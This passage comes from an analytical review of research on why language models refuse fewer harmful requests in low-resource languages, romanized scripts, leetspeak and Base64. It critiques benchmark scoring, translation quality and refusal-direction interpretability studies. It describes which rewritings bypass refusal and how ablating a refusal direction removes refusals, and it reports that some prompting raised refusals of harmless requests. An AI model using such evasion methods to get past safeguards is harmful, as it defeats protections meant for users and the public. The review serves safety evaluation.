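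With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier of languages and over 70% in the two lowest tiers. The paper describes a sharp break between the second and third tiers, but the third tier has only four languages, and results vary widely among them. Llama failed to refuse 15% of requests in Hindi, while Qwen and Aya failed to refuse 95% or more in Swahili.

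Translationese raised some of the mid-range rates substantially. Aya's rate in Korean, for example, rose from 14% to 51%. Ifebi and colleagues expect round-trip translation to change the meaning somewhat, so part of this rise may come from changes in what was requested.

Changing the script had the largest effect. Llama's failure rate for Hindi rose from 15% in its own script to 99% in Latin letters, and romanized Korean reached 98% or 99% on two of the models. This matters because people often type Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters. But the results for languages that already use Latin letters are hard to believe. Romanizing Yoruba should change little beyond its accents, yet Qwen's failure rate for Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%. In the paper, that 0% is listed as 38 points below English and Russian as 48 points below, which would make the Russian rate negative. An error in processing the data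 seems likelier than a real drop in failures, and until someone finds it, the figures for Hindi and Korean are provisional too.

The effect of code-switching varied less between tiers. Llama failed to refuse 82% of requests mixed with Yoruba and 46% of those mixed with Guaraní. Ifebi and colleagues think that mixing languages makes it harder for the model to identify the language. A simpler possibility is that the model couldn't process the translated words. The researchers translated exactly the words that distinguish a harmful request from its harmless counterpart, so a model that can't process Guaraní would receive what amounts to a harmless English sentence with a few unknown words. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) recommends matching the number of translated passages across conditions and reporting refusals separately from unsafe answers.

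The second recommendation applies to all the *Minionese* figures, because the benchmark counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, unless it is very short or in the wrong language. It doesn't check whether the reply is on topic. On AdvBench requests in Swahili, it gives Qwen2.5 7B an attack success rate of 96%. Atil and colleagues, who counted only unsafe replies, got 36% for the same model, language and source of requests. The judges and exact prompts also differed, but the counting rule is the most likely cause of the gap.

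In *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 7 of 100 harmful requests in Somali, gave harmful content in response to 12 and produced something unclassifiable for the other 81. Its failure rate is 93% if every non-refusal counts as a failure, but 12% if only harmful content does. Some of the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages remains under better measurement. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, while models often still answered harmless requests.

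### Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna attributes this order to how much of each language was in the training data.

The benchmark has only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests. A bigger problem is that the English requests are blunt questions, while those in the other languages wrap a similar aim in a story, a historical account or a piece of folklore. Faruna chose these framings because local users might write that way, which is a good reason to test them, but also reports that they increase compliance in English. A fair comparison therefore needs a wrapper condition that uses the same framings in English.

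The scoring also works against the African languages. The program looks for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal written in Yoruba may count as compliance. (The paper's summary measure has a slip as well. Faruna defines it as the proportion of English refusals lost, which would be 0.61 for Igala, but the table gives 0.55, the plain difference between the two rates.)

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026) found less uniform results. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model from the same family as Faruna's, was 7 points safer in Yoruba than in English and about equally safe in Nigerian Pidgin and English. Aya 101 was 35 points safer in Yoruba, but it understood only 28% of the prompts it received. At least some of Faruna's gap may therefore come from the framings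 and the scoring.

### Could bad translations produce the gap?

A badly translated request may no longer be harmful, or may no longer look harmful. This is a serious problem for tests in rare languages because translations tend to be worse in languages with less training text. *Minionese* relied on Google Translate even for Guaraní. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined a dataset whose creators used the same translation process and native-speaker checks for Hausa and Swahili. The Hausa translations were worse, and the creators kept the ones that fell below their own quality threshold.

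The gap remains even with good translations. Deng and colleagues compared their native speakers' translations with machine translations of the same requests, and ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe replies was 10.19% with the human versions and 11.15% with the machine versions. The rate in English was below 1%. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measured how the drawbacks of safety training differ between languages, also concluded that translation quality was an implausible explanation for the differences it found, based on automatic quality scores and native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language.

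Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, checked every Somali prompt and still found large differences in refusal for all four models:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

The figures are counts out of 100. They rule out bad prompts as the main cause of the missing refusals, but they show that most of the replies that replaced those refusals were not harmful. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English. When Dahir read the 30 Somali replies that counted as harmful, only nine, all from Gemma, were coherent Somali.

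Translation quality matters more for individual prompts than for averages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found only a weak overall link between translation quality and safety, but its measure of the safety gap averaged 0.582 for poorly translated prompts and 0.125 for well translated ones. Poor translations were also overrepresented among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, so a benchmark's most alarming examples are the ones most worth checking with a native speaker. Native speakers also reviewed 12 prompts that had extreme gaps despite perfect scores for translation accuracy, and found that five came across differently in their culture, for example as less threatening or less specific.

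### Which languages have researchers studied?

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. Three findings recur: refusal weakens in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages; further training in a new language can erode refusal even when the new data are harmless; and benchmarks translated from English miss harms specific to a place.

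Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they share materials. Yong and colleagues, *Minionese*, Atil and colleagues and Dahir all drew requests from AdvBench, so any peculiarity of that set affects all four. The review also overlooks at least one complication. It cites Atil and colleagues as finding that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but they concluded that jailbreaks reverse the order of vulnerability.

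African languages are the clearest gap in the evidence. The review's section on African benchmarks lists only three: *LSR*, a test of safety policies called UbuntuGuard, and Uhura, which measures truthfulness. The 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, which covered nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, found that researchers studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Its chart labels 43 languages, of which only Swahili, Zulu and Afrikaans come from sub-Saharan Africa. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which also covered about 30 other languages. Researchers making such large comparisons rarely have room to examine what counts as harmful to the speakers of each language.

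### Does anything besides refusal change?

Safety training is also meant to make models truthful and fair, and there are signs that these qualities weaken in rare languages too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. They also cite Saeed and colleagues (2026), who found subtle stereotypes in models' replies, mostly in low-resource settings. Refusal rates would not reveal either problem, since an innocent question can still get dangerous advice.

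*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested six open models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. It covered 33 topics in 38 languages, with 150 prompts per topic in each language. In one example, a user who has started eating only meat asks the model to confirm that this is the best diet. Of the two prepared replies, one agrees and the other points out that the scientific consensus favours a balanced diet.

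The models did not write anything. The researchers instead calculated which of the two prepared replies each model considered more probable. A language model assigns a probability to every token given the text before it, so a reply of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N gets the score

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Dividing by N keeps a longer reply from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher. Shah and colleagues chose this method because models often produce broken text in languages such as Lao, and a reader could not tell whether the model was agreeing with the user or failing to write a sentence.

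The researchers grouped the languages as high-resource, low-resource or "zero-shot", meaning almost absent from the data that teach models to follow instructions. The last group contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
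| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, which specializes in Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one, since most languages in the low-resource group are Indian. The rise in the zero-shot group was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activity, as for neutral ones, and Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most. In the general-purpose models, sycophancy also rises with the number of tokens needed per word. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence that inefficient tokenization is to blame, but it is a correlation, and languages whose words tokenizers split into many pieces usually also have the least training text.

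Two native or fluent speakers per language checked the translations. Their ratings matched 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they approved of a translation.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two replies avoids the problem of broken writing, but the model may still read the language poorly. A model that couldn't tell the replies' meanings apart would choose on other grounds, and it would pick the agreeing reply half the time if those grounds favoured neither. Most of the increases in the table move towards 50%. A loss of comprehension would also explain why the topic made so little difference. Some models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone can't explain. But in the paper's examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words, and language models assign higher probability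 to repeated text whether or not they understand it. Testing the models on choices with no opinion to agree with, such as between a sensible and a silly answer to a factual question, would show whether they can pick the better reply in Lao at all.

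## Did the model understand the request it failed to refuse?

A model that doesn't refuse a rewritten harmful request may have complied, or it may have misread the request and answered something else. Maddula found some extreme cases. Mistral 7B replied to a Base64 request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and it gave a recipe for tomato sauce when asked about attacking a database.

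Whether a model looks dangerous or safe depends on how its replies to misunderstood requests are counted, as in Dahir's Somali test. The five models Maddula tested gave 343 harmful answers to plain requests. When the same requests were encoded in Base64, the models gave no harmful answers, but they misunderstood 299 of the 343 and handled only 34 safely.

Most studies judge understanding from the reply. If the reply engages with the request, by answering or refusing it, the model has presumably read it. But refusals then count as evidence of understanding, so it is circular to ask whether models refuse what they understand. A model can also refuse without understanding much, for instance because it recognized one alarming word. Maddula acknowledges that a short refusal doesn't show that the model recovered the full meaning. An off-topic reply is ambiguous too, because a model that didn't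 use the request's meaning may still have been able to.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested understanding with tasks that give the model no opportunity to refuse. The tasks measure recovery, which is whether a model can identify or restore a rewritten request's meaning when asked.

### Three rewritings

The study used 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each request appeared in three ordinary written forms and three rewritten ones:

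| Ordinary form | "What time is it?" | Rewritten form | "What time is it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | كم الساعة؟ | Arabizi | kam el sa3a? |
| Hindi in Devanagari | समय क्या है? | ITRANS | samaya kyA hai? |
| English | What time is it? | Leetspeak | Wh47 71m3 15 17? |

Many Arabic speakers type online in Arabizi, which writes Arabic in Latin letters and uses digits for sounds that have no Latin letter, such as 3 for ع. It has no standard spelling. A model can learn it only from examples, so poor results in Arabizi might just mean that the training data contained too few examples.

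The other two rewritings are meant to rule out simpler explanations. ITRANS is a fixed scheme for writing Devanagari in Latin characters, and it preserves all the information in the original, so a failure in ITRANS can't be due to the rewriting losing part of the request. The failure could still come from a shortage of romanized Hindi in the training data. Bin Safi argues that it can't, because the conversion follows a rule, but the model still has to learn that rule from its training data. Leetspeak rules out poor knowledge of the language, because the original and the rewritten request are both in English.

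### Two tests that need no reply

In the main test, the model receives a rewritten request and four possible meanings in the ordinary script, labelled A to D. It is asked which option has the same meaning as the request and told that it doesn't have to carry the request out. Bin Safi then measures the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token, so the model never writes a response in which it could refuse or comply.

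Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The wrong options are the three other requests that share the most words with the correct one, so recognizing a single keyword is rarely enough. Small models tend to favour particular letters. In an early version, Gemma 3 1B chose B in only 2 of 180 questions, although the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. The final test therefore shows each of 50 requests four times, with the correct option in a different position each time.

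A format check tests whether a model can answer this kind of multiple-choice question. One option copies the text shown above it word for word, and the model passes if it picks that option more than 90% of the time. Bin Safi ran the check on six models with three rewritings each, and six of the 18 combinations failed. Of the 12 that passed, nine came from three Qwen models and three came from two other models.

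In the other test, the model converts an ITRANS request back to Devanagari, and the result is compared with the original character by character. The reported score is the share of requests with a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1, a lenient threshold. Five of six models scored above 97%, and their average similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. A model might also convert the letters without understanding the sentence, as a simple program can, so the four-option test is better evidence of understanding.

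In that test, models identified the meaning of requests more often than they engaged with them in all 12 combinations, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for Qwen3 4B in ITRANS, where the model identified the meaning of 96.5% of requests but engaged with only 16% of the same requests.

Some of this success may have come from matching sounds, since an Arabizi word and its Arabic original share most of their consonants. Bin Safi therefore repeated the test for Arabizi and ITRANS with the four options in English. Scores fell to between 47.0% and 75.5%, still 15.0 to 53.5 points above engagement. The models scored 91% to 99% when they matched ordinary Arabic or Hindi to the English options, so most of the difficulty was in reading the rewritten text.

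Even these gaps make recovery look better than it is, because a model that understood nothing would still score 25% by guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75. The table applies this correction to the scores with English options. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Arabizi: score | Corrected | Engaged | ITRANS: score | Corrected | Engaged |
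|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 42 | 4 | 68.5 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0 | 51 | 10 | 75.5 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0 | 51 | 16 | 70.5 | 61 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0 | 41 | 32 | 61.5 | 49 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 34 | 20 | 47.0 | 29 | 32 |

The gap remains large for the three Qwen models, at 33 to 45 points. It is at most 14 points for the other two models, and Llama in ITRANS engaged with slightly more requests than it could identify. Differences this small mean little with 50 requests per test. The finding that models can recover a request's meaning without using it is therefore well supported for Qwen but uncertain for the other families.

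The test also helps the model in ways an ordinary prompt doesn't, by naming the script and offering four readable meanings, one of which is correct. A wrapper condition that only named the script and let the model reply as usual would show how much of the gap comes from that hint.

### What the models wrote instead of refusing

Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, sorted the ten models' replies to all the harmful requests into four groups. These are the average percentages:

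| Reply | Arabic | Arabizi | Devanagari | ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2 | 25.4 | 92.5 | 31.8 | 98.0 | 47.8 |
| Answered on topic | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Off topic | 1.2 | 64.2 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 | 51.8 |
| Unusable | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The refusal rate fell by 50 to 68 points, and off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals. On-topic answers became slightly more common in ITRANS and slightly less common in the other two rewritings.

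An on-topic answer can still be harmless, for example if it only warns about explosives. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the 548 on-topic answers and found specific, usable harmful content in 116, or 1.0% of all 12,000 replies. Adding up the paper's figures for each model gives 50 from rewritten requests and 66 from requests in their ordinary form. By this measure, rewriting the requests didn't make the models more dangerous, even though the models refused them far less often.

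However, Bin Safi stopped the replies at 96 tokens, roughly 70 English words, so some may have ended before reaching any harmful detail. In a further 750 replies to rewritten requests, with a limit of 256 tokens, 1.5% contained specific harmful content, and the rate did not exceed 4.0% for any combination of model and rewriting. That is reassuring, but 256 tokens is still short for a set of instructions.

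The judge's labels are also less reliable for rewritten requests. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on whether a reply engaged with the request in 95.5% of cases for the English pair, 89.7% for the Arabic pair and 87.5% for the Hindi pair. When Claude Opus 4.8 labelled a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 95.0% of replies to Arabic requests, but only 76.7% of replies to Arabizi and 75.4% of replies to ITRANS. Such errors could shift the averages by several points but are unlikely to explain off-topic rates above 50%.

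The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma 2 2B refused 4% of the harmful Arabizi requests and Gemma 3 27B refused 74%. Models that responded sensibly to more of the harmless Arabizi requests also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96 across the ten models).

The link between understanding and refusal was much weaker for individual requests. Models refused 18.0% of the rewritten requests whose meaning they could identify and 8.1% of the others. A model that can identify a request's meaning in a multiple-choice test evidently doesn't always use that meaning when writing a reply.

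### Decoding before answering

If the model has the necessary information but doesn't use it, making it decode the request first should restore refusal. Bin Safi tested this on five models, with 50 harmful requests in each of the three rewritings. Each model was first asked to convert the request back to its ordinary script, then given its own output as the new request.

Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest gain was in ITRANS, where Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% when it received the requests in Devanagari. All five models gained in ITRANS, where their restored text was close to the original. In Arabizi they decoded less accurately, and three models gained only 6 to 10 points. When a model restored a harmful word as an innocent one, it answered the innocent question. Llama 3.2 3B decoded leetspeak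 so badly that its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%.

Qwen3 4B is the paper's leading example, but one of its failures complicates the main claim. The model picked the correct Arabic option for 78.5% of Arabizi requests and refused almost none of them. When it decoded the requests first, its refusal rate fell from 6% to zero. It could choose the right meaning from a list but couldn't write the request out well enough to recognize it as harmful. "Recoverable" can therefore mean quite different things depending on how much help the test provides.

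Bin Safi ran the decoding experiment only on harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the models would also start refusing harmless ones. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) gave nine audio models spoken requests, many of them mixing two languages, and instructed them to reconstruct anything unclear in English and check what the user wanted before replying. Seven of the nine models refused more harmful requests, but all nine refused more harmless ones. GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89%. The instruction to check the user's intent may have made the models suspicious, so decoding alone might cause fewer refusals of harmless requests. Running the decoding experiment on harmless requests would show whether it does.

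### Is safety training tied to the script?

The usual explanation for the drop in refusal, that models learned to refuse in one script and not in another, accounts for only part of it. A model that reads Arabizi but has never learned to refuse in it should comply, and such compliance was uncommon in Bin Safi's data. Still, among replies that engaged with the request, the share that were refusals fell from 94% in Arabic to 84% in Arabizi and, in Hindi, from 94% in Devanagari to 79% in ITRANS. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case, since only about a quarter of its engaged replies in ITRANS were refusals. There was no such drop in leetspeak.

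*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that further safety training with harmful requests in standard Arabic raised every tested model's refusal rate for harmful requests in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). But no model reached 90%, and three stayed below 55%. Refusal rates alone can't show whether the training didn't fully carry over to the new script or the models had trouble reading it.

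### Is it a failure of comprehension?

Others have argued that models often behave differently in rare languages because they don't understand the request. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call it "safety-by-failure" when this leads a model to give fewer unsafe replies. They tested models that accept both images and text, in up to 12 languages. PALO and PARROT, which learned most of their languages late in training from translated instructions, gave unsafe replies to 24–33% of harmful text requests in languages such as English and French. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it seldom refused requests in those languages. It often produced filler or described things that weren't in the picture.

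Qwen3-VL, whose training included many languages at every stage, showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe replies to 3% of English requests and 16% of Bengali ones. Malik and colleagues infer that it understood Bengali well enough for real gaps in safety to appear. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, including their safety training.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, found signs of the same problem in models built for particular countries. They wrote jailbreak prompts about local subjects, such as a type of housing fraud in South Korea, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Ten leading international models gave almost no irrelevant or incoherent replies. Among 27 local models, those that gave fewer unsafe replies tended to give more irrelevant ones (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly because a reply can't be counted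 as both, as the researchers note. But of the seven local models with unsafe rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant replies than refusals.

Both papers infer poor comprehension mainly from the replies, so they can't distinguish a model that can't read a request from one that could read it if asked. Answers to harmful requests are similarly ambiguous. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* points out that the model may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it without acting on it.

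A direct test shows that some models can't understand the request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had models write an English summary of each harmful request's goal. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did this correctly for 99.2% of requests in English, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. This result is compatible with Bin Safi's, because writing a summary is harder than choosing from four options. *TukaBench* (2026) found that harmless prompts in African languages also lead to more off-target replies than the same prompts in English.

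Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. Mixing two languages other than English in the same spoken request cut compliance with harmless requests from 70.9% to 55.7%, so it made the requests harder to understand. But compliance with harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, when misunderstanding alone should have reduced it too.

The rise is modest, however, because off-topic replies account for 7 of the roughly 12 points by which refusal fell. The result also depends on separating harmful answers from off-topic ones, the distinction on which the human annotators disagreed with each other most often. In the mixed-language condition, the judge matched their labels only 76.7% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusal can fall for both reasons at once than that comprehension matters little.

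### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Each of the three explanations seems to fit some models better than others. Small models often can't read Igbo or Lao even when asked to. The Qwen models in Bin Safi's study could often read ITRANS but usually didn't use what they read. More capable models understand more of these requests, so when they fail to refuse, they are more likely to comply.

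Nawal and colleagues found this difference between small and large models in agents that could fetch a web page containing help with a harmful task. After fetching the page, the four small models gave harmful replies 64.3% of the time for English requests and 52.7% for requests in the four lower-resource languages. For four closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. The larger open models and the closed ones could also summarize 60.1% to 94.7% of the requests in those languages.

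The small models' apparent improvement came from requests they hadn't understood. With copyright requests excluded, their rate of harmful replies to requests they could summarize was about the same as in English (71.0%, compared with 67.9%). For the other requests, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7%. Such comparisons need care because translation itself affects which requests a model understands. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* warns that restricting the analysis to understood requests compares a different set of requests, and recommends it only as a secondary check.

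Bin Safi tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. The largest had the highest rate of harmful replies in Arabizi, at 4.0%, and also refused the most Arabizi requests, so reading the script well made both responses more likely. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, so the low rate of harmful replies in Bin Safi's study may not hold for frontier models. Because they would misread fewer requests, their rate would depend much more on whether their safety training covers the format.

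## What happens inside the model when refusal does not follow?

A model's reply may not show whether the model failed to recognize the harm in a request or recognized it but did not refuse. With an open model, researchers can examine the computation between the request and the reply. Their results differ on which failure is more common, partly because the researchers measure different things.

### Activations and directions

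A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes their effect as two additions:

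activations after the layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers usually read it at the last token of the prompt, where the model generates the first token of its reply.

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations of each group at one layer, and take the difference:

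v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is a group's average and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, so v has length 1. A new request with activations h gets the harmfulness score h · v, which measures how far h lies along v.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If harmful English requests average (5, 5) and harmless ones average (2, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and the harmless average scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the threshold halfway between them is 4.5.

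In another language, harmful requests might average (3, 2.5) and harmless ones (1, 0.5). These score 3.8 and 1.0 along the English direction, so harmful requests still rank higher. But a model that refused only requests scoring above 4.5 would now answer the typical harmful request.

Many papers measure separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. As *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) points out, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every score equally therefore leaves it unchanged, even if the shift stops the model from refusing.

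### Why researchers also change the activations

A high AUC shows that a researcher can extract information about harmfulness from the activations, but the model may not use that information. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an extreme case in Codestral-Mamba 7B, a coding model with little safety training. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly, yet the model rarely refused. Amplifying its refusal direction never made it refuse. Small changes had no effect, and larger ones made its text incoherent.

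To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change its activations while it runs. They can remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h · v)v. In the example, this turns (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on something along that direction. Researchers can also add the direction by replacing h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength. Adding 2v to the activations that scored 3.8 raises their score to 5.8, above the threshold.

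If adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse a request in some language, the rest of the model can still produce a refusal in that language. This doesn't show that the model had recognized the harm, since Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose method most of this research follows, found that adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too.

Harmfulness and refusal can correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found harmfulness represented at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. A single direction measured at the end of the prompt, as in some papers, may therefore mix the two.

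### A weaker signal in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto looked for signs that models had recognized the harm in requests they failed to refuse. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

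The researchers computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 7B and to below 15% in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most and well above chance in all, including Amharic, in which Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests.

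However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores, as in the numerical example. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations increased refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their peak refusal rate. A threshold set on high-resource languages also classified low-resource requests poorly, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

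Aziz and colleagues used this finding to build a repair. A classifier first judges whether the request is harmful. It combines ten directions and is calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If it judges the request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its reply, and otherwise it removes the direction. The main outcome is the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones in the same language. The gap averaged 54.5 points with the repair, compared with 33.6 for CAST and 6.8 for AdaSteer, two earlier methods that received the same examples.

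Those baselines make the improvement look larger than it is. The unmodified models already had a harm gap of 34.0 points. CAST did not improve it on average, and AdaSteer reduced it, mainly by making the models refuse over half of the harmless requests. The new method increased the gap by about 20 points, which is roughly two fifths of the increase needed to match the gap of about 87 points in high-resource languages.

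The results also varied by model. The last column of this table shows the share of the remaining failures in which the classifier had flagged the request and the method had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Harm gap before | Harm gap after | Failures despite the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 15.3 | 42.4 | 67.8% |
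| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 60.1 | 79.6 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 26.6 | 41.5 | 50.3% |

For Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were classification errors, which a better threshold might fix. Low scores can't explain all of Qwen's failures. In Amharic, the classifier correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse most of those even with the direction added. It may have been unable to read the requests, or to write a refusal in Amharic.

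The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The experiments show, as Aziz and colleagues write in their conclusion, that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures. The experiments don't show that the models understood the requests, because the study measured refusal without testing whether the models recovered the requests' meaning. Some requests counted as unrefused may have received off-topic replies.

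### Languages in which the English direction works poorly

*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a refusal direction computed in one language works in others if the model refuses reliably in the original language. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated those experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

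Adding the English refusal direction lowered the failure rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik themselves were of little use. For example, removing the Bashkir direction raised the refusal rate for harmful Bashkir requests from about 12% to 28% instead of lowering it, probably because the model's activations for harmful and harmless Bashkir requests overlapped so much that the difference between their averages was mostly noise.

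Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remains in another language. If r is the difference between the two averages, before scaling to length 1, the retained percentage is

100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

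In the numerical example, r is (3, 4) in English and (2, 2) in the other language, which gives 100 × 14 / 25 = 56%. In the actual experiments, which covered three models and four languages, 11 of the 12 values for direct translations were between −7.4% and 8.6%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Half the values were negative, so in those cases harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones.

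Native speakers also rewrote each translated request to suit the local culture. The differences computed from these versions pointed in almost the same direction as those from the direct translations (cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical directions). Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concept but don't connect it to refusal. But both calculations subtract the same harmless average, so anything that distinguishes the harmless prompts from both harmful sets, such as subject or style, would also make the directions similar. The researchers call their evidence correlational and acknowledge that models split text in some languages, especially Amharic, into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts.

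### The geometry in *Minionese*

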